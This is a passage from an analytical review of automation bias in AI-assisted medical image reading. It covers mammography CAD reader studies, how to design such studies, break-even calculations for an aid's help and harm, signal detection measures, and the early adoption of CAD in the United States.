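Taib and colleagues, like Alberdi's group before them, used mistakes that a real product had made. Such mistakes are realistic, but they tend to occur on difficult cases, so the results mean little unless readers also judge the same cases without the tool. Researchers who make up the tool's output themselves can choose which cases it gets wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast findings. They saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on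 Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are some of the largest effects in the literature, but they don't show how many correct judgements the wrong suggestions overturned. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the comparison is between different mammograms, and some of the 12 might have been hard to categorise anyway. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning half the readers to see the correct suggestion for a case and the other half to see a wrong one. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, and because the system always made a suggestion, the study couldn't test how readers respond when a tool flags nothing.

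*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) misreports this result. It states that readers in the experiment incorrectly followed the AI information in 20 to 45% of cases, but those are the percentages of cases they got right.

A third option is to run a working model on unfamiliar material and use the errors it makes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with a model's estimate in view. The researchers had trained the model on only one of the three image collections they used, and it was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others.

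The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the model, which is called a negative consultation. The rate must have been higher among experts who were right alone and then saw a wrong estimate, because the 560 also include assessments in which the model was right or the expert was already wrong. But some experts might have changed their answers within two weeks even without the model, as readers in the British trial often did.

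Another 29 assessments changed from wrong to right after the expert saw a correct estimate from the model. Experts' average error also fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But when experts followed the model's advice across the 25% line, their assessments changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A study that reported only one of these measures would be misleading.

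### How many errors, and what readers should know

Including more errors gives a more precise estimate of how readers respond to them, but also makes readers more likely to notice the errors and stop trusting the aid. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) kept errors fairly rare in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, and the AI output was false on 12. Only four of the 12 were misses, so each session produced 24 readings with a miss. In the study by Taib and colleagues, nearly half the output was wrong, which gave 140 readings with a miss.

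Readers don't necessarily notice a high error rate. Ten of the 20 CAD readers in the 2004 experiment filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although it had missed about twice the usual share. Five found its prompts more useful than in the trial, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. With only half the readers responding, it's unclear how typical these answers were. A similar questionnaire would still be easy to add to any such study.

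Whether to warn readers depends on what the study is for. If hospitals want to know what happens when an aid fails unexpectedly, warning readers that many of its outputs are wrong would remove the surprise. If users will be trained on the aid's weaknesses, readers in the study should receive the same training. The British trial did something like this by showing readers cases in which CAD often produces inappropriate prompts. Bernstein and colleagues instead varied the instructions, telling readers in one condition that the AI results would not be kept.

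Readers also need a reason to trust the aid. Dratsch and colleagues tried to build trust with the ten correct suggestions at the start, while the readers in the 2004 experiment already knew CAD from the trial. A short run of correct output is a rough substitute for months of routine use. It might create too much trust, because no real aid is always right, or too little, because readers have not had time to form the habit of checking less. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had limited experience with AI support, so their results may not show how regular users would behave.

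### The order of the sessions and the gap between them

Readers who see the same cases twice may remember some of them. The gap between readings was at least one week in the British trial, two weeks in the pathology study and six weeks in the eye-tracking study. A longer gap makes remembering less likely but gives readers more time to change in other ways.

The order in which people read with and without AI matters at least as much. The British trial randomised it, but the pathologists and the readers in the eye-tracking study always worked without AI first. If they remembered cancers from the first round, they should have caught more of them in the second, which would have made the AI system look less harmful than it was.

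It is harder to rule out that readers simply became less inclined to recall anyone by the second round. Taib and colleagues found that specificity on the 14 false alarms rose from 21% to 39% with AI, which means that in the first round the median reader wanted to recall 11 of these 14 healthy women. A general reluctance to recall would make readers miss more cancers and recall fewer healthy women, and both happened. The eye tracking is some evidence against this explanation, because eye movements changed only on cases the AI system got wrong. Sensitivity on the 26 correctly marked cancers is a more direct check, since a general reluctance to recall should lower that too.

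A crossover design avoids most of this difficulty. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, divided 20 brain scans into two sets. In the first session, readers had AI support for only one set, and in the second, at least four weeks later, they had it only for the other. Any general change between sessions therefore affects aided and unaided readings alike.

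### How many readers and cases

The standard reader study has a multi-reader multi-case design. Several readers all judge the same cases under both conditions, and the analysis allows for two sources of chance, namely which readers took part and which cases they saw. Suppose researchers measure how much an aid changes readers' detection of the cancers it misses. With R readers and C missed cancers, the uncertainty in the average change is approximately:

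variance = V_R / R + V_C / C + V_E / (R × C)

V_R is how much the aid's effect varies between readers, V_C is how much it varies between cancers, and V_E is the remaining inconsistency between readings. Adding readers reduces the V_R and V_E terms but not the V_C term, so if the study includes only a few cancers the tool missed and they happen to be unusual, more readers would not correct for that.

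The example below uses invented standard deviations of 10 percentage points between readers, 20 between cancers and 50 for the rest.

| Readers | Missed cancers | Readings per condition | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 140 | ±15 points |
| 40 | 14 | 560 | ±12 points |
| 10 | 56 | 560 | ±9 points |

Quadrupling the number of readers or the number of cancers takes the same amount of reading, but here extra cancers help more. The reverse would be true if readers differed more than cancers did.

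Some researchers overlook this in their published calculations. Kim and colleagues treated each reading as a separate piece of evidence when they estimated that they needed at least 208, and they collected 360 from nine readers. They were studying how false alarms affect readers, but only ten of the 20 scans contained any. Each experience level had three readers, so two or three unusual people or scans could change the results considerably.

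The eye-tracking result has a similar limit. If all ten readers did worse on the missed cancers, other readers would probably do worse on those 14 too. We can be less sure that the drop would be as large on a different 14. Anyone planning such a study should therefore decide how many missed cancers it needs before deciding how many other cases to add.

### Why false alarms mislead some readers and not others

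In both the 2004 and the 2026 experiments, the tool's misses led readers to miss more cancers. The evidence on false alarms is less consistent. In the aneurysm study, the three least experienced readers were confident that there was no aneurysm in 63% of their readings of the falsely marked places when they worked without AI. When they could see the false alarms, the figure was 23%. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the false alarms, compared with nine times without AI. Moderately experienced readers changed less, and the ratings of the most experienced hardly changed. In the eye-tracking study, however, when the AI gave a false alarm for a healthy woman, readers recalled fewer of these women with AI than without it. The 2004 group that used CAD also had a slightly higher specificity than the unaided group.

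Experience probably explains part of the difference. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, while the readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience. But these experienced readers did much worse on the cancers that the AI system missed. Experience helps a reader recognise that a marked spot is a false alarm, but it helps less with a missed cancer if the reader never looks closely at the unmarked place.

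The readers' starting points also differed. Readers in the eye-tracking study already recalled most of the healthy women in question before they saw any AI output, so false alarms could do little to worsen their results. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study at first dismissed most of the falsely marked places, so a false alarm could easily raise their suspicion.

The form of the output may matter as well. The software in the eye-tracking study marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 and displayed the score. In one case described by AuntMinnie, a normal mammogram had three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. The researchers counted the software's output as a false alarm, but a reader could reasonably take a score of 35 to mean that cancer was unlikely. If so, the readers were following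 the aid rather than resisting it, and in this case its low scores led them to the right answer.

Kim and colleagues also told readers to look at the AI marks before the original scan, whereas readers in the 2004 experiment looked at the films first. The viewing order seems less likely to explain the difference. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the prompts, but raised about as many false alarms.

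A false alarm can change what a reader thinks of one spot without changing the decision about the patient. Alberdi and colleagues found that false prompts made readers more likely to classify harmless features as cancer, even though the British trial had found no significant change in specificity. Their analysis covered only women who had cancer, so it could not show whether false prompts would lead to healthy women being recalled. Readers may also act on a finding they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding they doubted, for fear of legal consequences. Readers in an experiment without real patients probably feel much less of that pressure.

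### Are the test sets too artificial?

Half the women in the 2004 test set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. CAD missed two thirds of the cancers in the test set. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledged the objection that people may behave differently in such conditions, and cited a study in which readers' accuracy on a test set correlated weakly with their accuracy in clinical work. They replied mainly that both groups saw the same cases, so the high share of cancers is unlikely to explain why one group did worse.

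This reply is sound but incomplete, because a high share of cancers could also change how much an aid influences people. The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggests that it does. They used mammograms from 758 women in Swedish screening, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists read the set without AI and, six weeks later, with it, and their decisions were compared with those made in the original screening. In the original screening and both later readings, two readers examined each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged.

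| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test set without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test set with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI system alone | 69% | 96% |

The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to recall women. The AI system, which the researchers had set up for ordinary screening, then shifted the radiologists' decisions part of the way back towards its own balance of misses and false alarms. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed without it. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

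If this explanation is right, some of the harm in such experiments occurs because the aid removes excess caution that the test set created. Readers in ordinary screening already recall few healthy women, so an aid has less excess caution to remove. The explanation could also apply to the eye-tracking study. On its false-alarm cases, the median reader recalled about 79% of the healthy women without AI and about 61% with it.

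The comparison has its own weaknesses, though. The original screening radiologists were different people and knew about previous biopsies and any symptoms. Two of the three test radiologists co-wrote the paper, and the session without AI always came first. The rise in sensitivity from 61% to 81% is too large to ignore, but the share of cancers may not have caused all of it.

The 2004 experiment included an unrealistic number of aid errors. A third of its cases without any prompts were cancers, compared with between about a twelfth and a quarter in the British trial's sets. Readers who had learned from the trial how far to trust an absence of CAD prompts would have trusted it too much in the experiment's set, without being unreasonable. Strictly speaking, the experiment measured what happens when an aid gets worse and nobody tells its users. This can happen in practice. In an editorial that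 Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook changes in performance after an update to the AI software or the mammography machine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises a similar objection to the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because the simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening. For the same reason, he treats the eye-tracking result as a signal.

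That seems a fair reading of both studies, but an unrealistic error rate matters only for some uses of the results. These experiments estimate how much worse readers do on a case when the aid gets it wrong, but how often the aid is wrong has to be estimated from its record in real screening. A fall of 32 percentage points on cancers the aid missed does not mean that a screening programme will miss 32% more cancers, because the aid will mark most cancers.

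It is harder to know whether the fall would be as large under ordinary conditions. Evans and colleagues tested readers under such conditions by adding known cancers to a hospital's normal workload. Researchers could do the same in a clinic that already uses an aid, adding cancers that the aid had missed and randomly hiding its output for half the readings. Readers would then see a realistic share of cancers and use an aid they knew from daily work. The study would take months and need safeguards to keep the added cases apart from real patients' records, but it would measure the fall under ordinary conditions.

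## Calculating whether the tool's help outweighs its harm

An aid may help readers a little on the many cancers it marks and mislead them badly on the few it misses. Whether they find more cancers overall depends on three numbers: the aid's sensitivity (s), the gain in readers' detection of the cancers it marks (g), and the loss in their detection of the cancers it misses (l). The change in readers' sensitivity is:

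change = s × g − (1 − s) × l

Suppose readers working alone catch 90% of the cancers the aid would mark and 70% of those it would miss. With the aid, these rates become 90% plus g and 70% minus l. The 90% and 70% cancel out when the unaided result is subtracted from the aided one, which leaves g and l, each weighted by the share of cancers it applies to. Help and harm balance when:

s = l / (l + g)

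In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI system had missed was 32 percentage points lower with the system than without it, so l is 0.32. If the marks raise detection of the other cancers by 5 points, g is 0.05 and the break-even sensitivity is 0.32 / 0.37, or about 86.5%. An aid with 90% sensitivity then raises readers' overall sensitivity by 1.3 points (4.5 gained, 3.2 lost), and one with 80% sensitivity lowers it by 2.4 points (4.0 gained, 6.4 lost). If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, readers find about 0.8 more cancers with the first aid and about 1.4 fewer with the second than they would unaided.

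The break-even point depends heavily on g and l:

| | Loss of 10 points | Loss of 20 points | Loss of 32 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 points | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Gain of 5 points | 67% | 80% | 86.5% |
| Gain of 10 points | 50% | 67% | 76% |

Small studies can't measure l precisely enough to settle close cases. With a margin of error of 15 points, which is plausible for ten readers and 14 missed cancers, l could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.47. The break-even sensitivity would then be between 77% and 90%, so it would be unclear whether an aid with 85% sensitivity helps or harms.

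### Why the gain is often small

A mark doesn't help readers find a cancer they would have found anyway. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) and found that all 50 readers had recalled 18 of the 60 cancers without prompts.

The aid also helps less when it misses the same cancers that readers miss. Povyakalo and colleagues called a cancer difficult if at least half the readers missed it without CAD. CAD marked 82% of the 45 easier cancers but only 27% of the 15 difficult ones. The average reader missed about 15 of the 60 cancers, mostly difficult ones. CAD marked more than two thirds of all 60 cancers but only about six of those 15, assuming it was equally likely to mark any cancer within each group. Even a reader who acted on every correct mark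 would therefore have detected at most about six more cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues therefore suggest tuning an aid to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, which could help readers more than raising the aid's average sensitivity. They cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that the best settings for a computer working alone are not always the best for a computer and a person working together. For example, a designer could raise s by making the aid mark more places. But if most of the extra marks are false, readers may take marks less seriously (lowering g) and find the absence of marks more reassuring (raising l).

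For this reason, g and l may change when s changes. The comparison above gave the 80% and 90% aids the same g and l, but readers may trust a better aid more when it flags nothing. If l rose from 0.32 to 0.45 for the 90% aid, the whole benefit would disappear. A manufacturer that improves its software can't assume that the old reader study still applies.

The formula also treats all cancers as equally important and ignores healthy women. The same calculation works for specificity if s is the aid's specificity, g is the gain on normal cases it leaves unmarked, and l is the loss on normal cases it marks. Small changes in specificity affect many people. If the 90% aid also lowered readers' specificity by half a percentage point, they would recall about 50 more healthy women in every 10,000 screened, or about 64 for each extra cancer found. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a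 false recall does compared with a missed cancer.

### Correcting for the test set's error rate

The raw average from a test set is misleading if the aid makes more errors there than it does in use. In the eye-tracking study, the AI system missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. If readers' sensitivity rose by 5 points for the cancers the system detected and fell by 32 points for those it missed, their sensitivity over all 40 would fall by about 8 points. If the same system missed only 10% of cancers in a screening programme, and readers responded to it in the same way, their sensitivity would rise by 1.3 points.

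The correction is to measure the aid's effect separately for cancers it marks and cancers it misses, then weight each effect by how common that group is in the programme where people will use the aid. Alberdi and colleagues recommend doing the same with groups defined by type of case and type of reader. They prefer groupings that a clinic can measure before it introduces the aid. A clinic could use breast density or the kind of abnormality, but it can't know in advance which patients have cancers that most readers would miss.

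Reweighting doesn't correct a poor estimate of g or l. In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi's group, readers with CAD found fewer of the correctly marked cancers than a separate group without it. Taken literally, this result makes g negative, which would mean that even a perfect aid does harm. A difference between the groups in how readily they recalled women probably distorts both estimates.

Reweighting also cannot show how readers would behave if the aid were wrong less often. Readers may check less when errors are rare, so l could be larger in practice than in the test. Alberdi and colleagues call the weighted estimate preliminary, partly because the share of women with cancer probably affects how strongly readers rely on an aid.

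### Counting changed decisions

Researchers often report how many decisions changed after readers saw the aid's output. In the invented example below, one reader reviews 100 cancer cases, first without the aid and then with it.

| | Aid marked the cancer | Aid missed the cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Found without the aid | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Missed without, found with | 6 | 1 | 7 |
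| Found without, missed with | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Found with the aid | 68 | 7 | 75 |

A positive consultation happens when the reader corrects a wrong judgement after seeing correct output. The reader did this six times here, out of 16 opportunities (38%). The reader also had six negative consultations, changing a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing incorrect output, but out of only 12 opportunities (50%). If the researchers divided by all 100 cancers instead, the negative consultation rate would be 6%, and the reader would seem much less easily misled.

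Rosbach and colleagues calculated their 7% rate this way, and noted that an earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical tasks. These rates depend on how often the aid was wrong in each study, so similar rates don't show that the readers were equally easy to mislead.

The switching rate is how often readers adopt the aid's answer when it differs from their own. In the example, the reader and the aid disagreed about 28 cancers, and the reader switched on 12 of them, or 43%. Whether a high rate is good depends on how often the aid is right in these disagreements, so the rate means little unless researchers report it separately for correct and incorrect output.

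Some of a reader's decisions change for reasons unrelated to the aid. A reader who has a 70% chance of recalling a particular cancer on any occasion will find it the first time and miss it the second 21% of the time, and do the reverse equally often. Counting only the changes from right to wrong therefore exaggerates the harm. Subtracting the wrong-to-right changes from the right-to-wrong ones removes this inconsistency on average. Povyakalo and colleagues use the fact that the change in sensitivity equals the share of decisions the aid helped minus the share it hindered. In the example, the reader found seven cancers only with the aid and eight only without it, for a net loss of one. Among the 20 cancers the aid missed, the net loss was five, or 25 percentage points, which is the value of l in the break-even formula.

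Many experiments instead ask for a first answer and then immediately show the aid's output. This leaves less time for answers to change at random, but the first answer is not truly unaided if readers take less care over it because they know help is coming.

When readers estimate a number, researchers can measure how far they move towards the aid's estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

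weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (aid's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees the aid's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the aid's, and it falls outside 0 to 1 if the pathologist moves away from the advice or overshoots it. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1, dividing the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance from the aid's estimate. Their average was 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway. But this version ignores direction. If the pathologist had moved away from the advice, from 20% to 10%, the result would be 0.25, as if she had partly accepted it.

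Counting changed decisions also does not measure how large the errors are. Experts in the pathology study made 19 negative consultations with a time limit and 19 without, but their average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance.

Another common measure is accuracy reported separately for cases where the aid was right and cases where it was wrong, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. Since 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, this implies an overall accuracy of about 62%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, their accuracy would be about 77%. Calculating g or l would also require results for the same cases read unaided.

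### Worse judgement or more reluctance to recall

Readers who miss more cancers may have become worse at telling cancer from normal tissue, or they may now need stronger evidence before recalling anyone. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates these possibilities. In this theory, each image produces some amount of suspicion in the reader, who recalls the woman if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Images with cancer produce more suspicion on average, but some normal images produce more than some images with cancer.

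Let H be the share of cancers that readers recall and F the share of normal cases they recall. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that readers are better at telling cancer from normal tissue, and a higher c means that they are more reluctant to recall. In the 2004 experiment, among images without any marks, readers with CAD recalled 21% of the cancers and 6% of the normal cases. Readers without CAD recalled 46% and 12% of the same cases. For the readers with CAD, z(21%) is −0.81 and z(6%) is −1.55, so d′ is 0.75 and c is 1.18.

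| | d′ with CAD | d′ without CAD | c with CAD | c without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks on the image | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Cancers correctly marked, normal cases falsely marked | 2.28 | 2.41 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

The CAD group's recall threshold was higher by 0.34 on marked images and by 0.54 on unmarked ones. Part of the difference therefore looks like a general reluctance to recall, with some extra reluctance when the image had no marks. Discrimination on unmarked images was also lower with CAD, but the probably invisible cancers account for some of that. Excluding those cancers, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. If their false recall rates stayed the same, d′ would be about 1.11 with CAD and 1.28 without it.

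This suggests that the missing marks changed how much evidence readers required more than how well they could see the cancers, although only five unmarked cancers remain in the comparison. Some increase in the threshold is sensible because an unmarked image is less likely to contain cancer. Judging whether readers raised it too far requires not only d′ and c but also the aid's error rates and the relative harms of missed cancers and false recalls.

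The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for cancers and normal cases. Pooling readers with different thresholds, as here, usually makes d′ look lower than it is for a typical reader. A reader who never looks at part of the image may also produce the same numbers as one who looks and dismisses what is there.

### An average that hid gains and losses

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the original trial, which had found no significant average effect of CAD and no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. They measured each reader's ability without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0 for a reader who recalls women at random and 1 for a perfect reader. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then fitted statistical models of how the chance of finding a cancer depended on its difficulty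 and the reader's ability, with and without CAD.

For the 44 less able readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most able readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The loss was about nine times as large but applied to far fewer readings. CAD led to about 32 more correct decisions in the first group's 1,980 readings and about 13 fewer in the second group's 90.

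Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, with good reason. They used a plot of the estimated effects to choose the cut-off that best separated the readers CAD seemed to help from those it seemed to hinder, then tested the groups on the same data. Choosing a cut-off this way tends to make the difference look larger and more certain than it is.

The six best readers may also have been partly lucky. The researchers picked them for their results without CAD, and people picked for a high score tend to score lower the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect was unimportant because readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but a p-value of 0.08 in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Without CAD, the six readers found 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers found 29%. If that difference was entirely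 luck, it could explain up to 11 of the 14.5 points.

It is also unclear whether CAD's failure to mark some cancers caused the loss. When the researchers repeated the comparison separately for cancers that CAD had marked correctly and those it had not, they found no significant effect in either group. The reanalysis is stronger evidence that an average can hide opposite effects than that CAD harms the best readers. A new study could test for such harm by classifying readers on one set of cases and measuring CAD's effect on another.

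If the pattern is real, the break-even sensitivity is higher for skilled readers, so the same software could help one clinic and harm another with similar patients.

### Choosing what to compare with

All these calculations compare a reader who has the aid with the same reader working alone. This comparison is right if a person must make the decision and the only question is whether to provide an aid. If the aid could make some decisions by itself, its accuracy without a reader matters too.

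*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

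Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying bird pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

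A simple calculation supports this for the bird pictures. Suppose that whenever a person and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, the person switches to the aid's answer with probability a, whoever is right. Then:

accuracy with the aid = (1 − a) × person's accuracy + a × aid's accuracy

If people switch to the AI's answer equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, the resulting accuracy always lies between theirs alone and the AI's. Switching this way in about 78% of disagreements would produce the 69% accuracy for hotel reviews. It could not produce the 90% accuracy for bird pictures, where the separate accuracies were 81% and 73%, so people must have been selective about which AI answers they accepted or when they looked again.

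The same formula applies to sensitivity. Readers who follow an aid indiscriminately will find more cancers if the aid is more sensitive than they are and fewer if it is less sensitive, so automation bias can improve the average result.

More recent results on generative AI are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments in the analysis, because most did not report how well the AI did alone. That figure shrinks to 0.20 when outliers are removed.

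For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. *AutoAnalysis* also found that smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people working alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The analysis combines writing, decision-making and other tasks, and it excludes simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so its averages can't replace a test of a particular screening aid.

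The evidence from medicine is similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

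Comparing the combination of person and AI with whichever does better alone can be misleading in small experiments. If the two are about equally good, one will often score higher by luck, which makes the combination look worse than it is. This is also the wrong comparison where nobody would let the AI decide alone.

### Comparing whole screening pathways

In programmes with double reading, evaluators should compare an aided reader with the existing team. A 2024 simulation compared five ways of using AI with the existing system in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. It used records of 149,105 screening visits. The table shows the results before the researchers allowed the AI's output to influence any reader, so for the single reader with AI support it gives the average for individual radiologists.

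| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| Single reader with AI support | 66.3% | 95.6% |
| AI replaces the second reader | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| AI decides the clearest cases, readers the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% |
| AI decides whether a case gets one reader or the full process | 77.2% | 95.7% |

The AI system was better than the average radiologist but worse than the current team. A company could truthfully say that its product outperforms radiologists, even though a programme that replaced its team with that product would miss more cancers.

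The researchers then modelled automation bias by simulating readers who switched to the AI's answer in up to half of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right. This improved a single reader's results, as the formula above predicts when the AI has a sensitivity of 75.0% and the average reader 66.3%. Switching in half of disagreements would raise that reader's sensitivity to about 71%.

Automation bias had the opposite effect when the AI replaced the second reader. In that pathway, only the third reader saw the AI's output. Third readers had a sensitivity of 97.5% in disputed cases, so following the AI made them miss cancers they would otherwise have caught. Even so, the pathway's sensitivity didn't fall below the current system's until they switched to the AI's decision in roughly 30% of disagreements.

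The results of the pathway in which the AI chose the number of readers depended most on how well people judged its advice. If readers switched to the AI's answer only when it was right, switching in 15% of disagreements was enough to match the current system. If they switched only when it was wrong, sensitivity could fall to about 73%. Switching regardless of whether the AI was right made little difference.

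These switching rates were assumptions, and the simulation did not include readers who search less carefully because cancer is rarer among the cases the AI sends them. The 30% margin may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because the fall from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking study is equivalent to readers giving up 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have caught when the AI missed them. Those readers worked alone on an unusual set of cases, whereas a third reader in Victoria knows that two earlier readings disagreed, so has a reason to look closely. A programme considering this pathway would need to measure how often its own third readers give up a correct recall after seeing the AI's output.

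## What happened when computer-aided detection entered mammography

American clinics made CAD part of routine breast screening before researchers had measured its effect in ordinary practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system, R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, in June 1998. The FDA's approval order describes it as a check against oversights. The radiologist completes an ordinary reading before looking at the places the software has marked.

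### What the approval evidence measured

CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, which would mean finding about eight of the 20 they had been missing. An FDA medical officer told the agency's advisers that the device could pick out 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for review, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

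These figures depended on how well the software marked cancers. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe the early studies in CAD's favour as laboratory work that measured this on selected mammograms. Such studies estimate the software's sensitivity but not how radiologists respond to its marks. The optimistic assumption is that radiologists act on the correct marks, dismiss the false ones, and detect unmarked cancers as well as they did before.

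That assumption looked safe under the approved procedure, because a radiologist who has already finished a full reading can only add findings. But nobody could tell from the software's marks whether radiologists would still read as carefully once they knew the marks were coming. Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA* reports that a later version of R2's software marked 20% fewer suspicious places and that the company tested it on data from the original approval trials. Those data could show whether the new version still marked the cancers, but not whether radiologists would feel more reassured now that it marked nothing more often.

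Some early studies took place in clinics. Usually, a radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then immediately looked at CAD's marks and recorded a second decision. The most optimistic estimate from CAD's supporters was a 20% gain in sensitivity, according to Lehman and colleagues. But radiologists may have searched less thoroughly the first time because they knew they would see the marks, so some of that gain may come from cancers they would otherwise have found themselves.

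### How quickly it spread

In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues, who report these figures, write that Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20. They estimated the total cost at more than $400 million a year.

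Money was probably only part of the reason. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, who led several studies of CAD, also pointed to radiologists' legitimate fear of missing cancers. A clinic that bought CAD was paid for using it and could tell patients it was taking an extra precaution. The clinic would have had trouble noticing any harm, since a typical clinic sees few missed cancers in a year.

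### Before and after adoption

In 2007, Fenton's team published a study of CAD in community practice. It used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research network that links mammograms to cancer registries. The records covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during those years, all using ImageChecker. The team compared these seven before and after adoption, and with the 36 that never adopted it.

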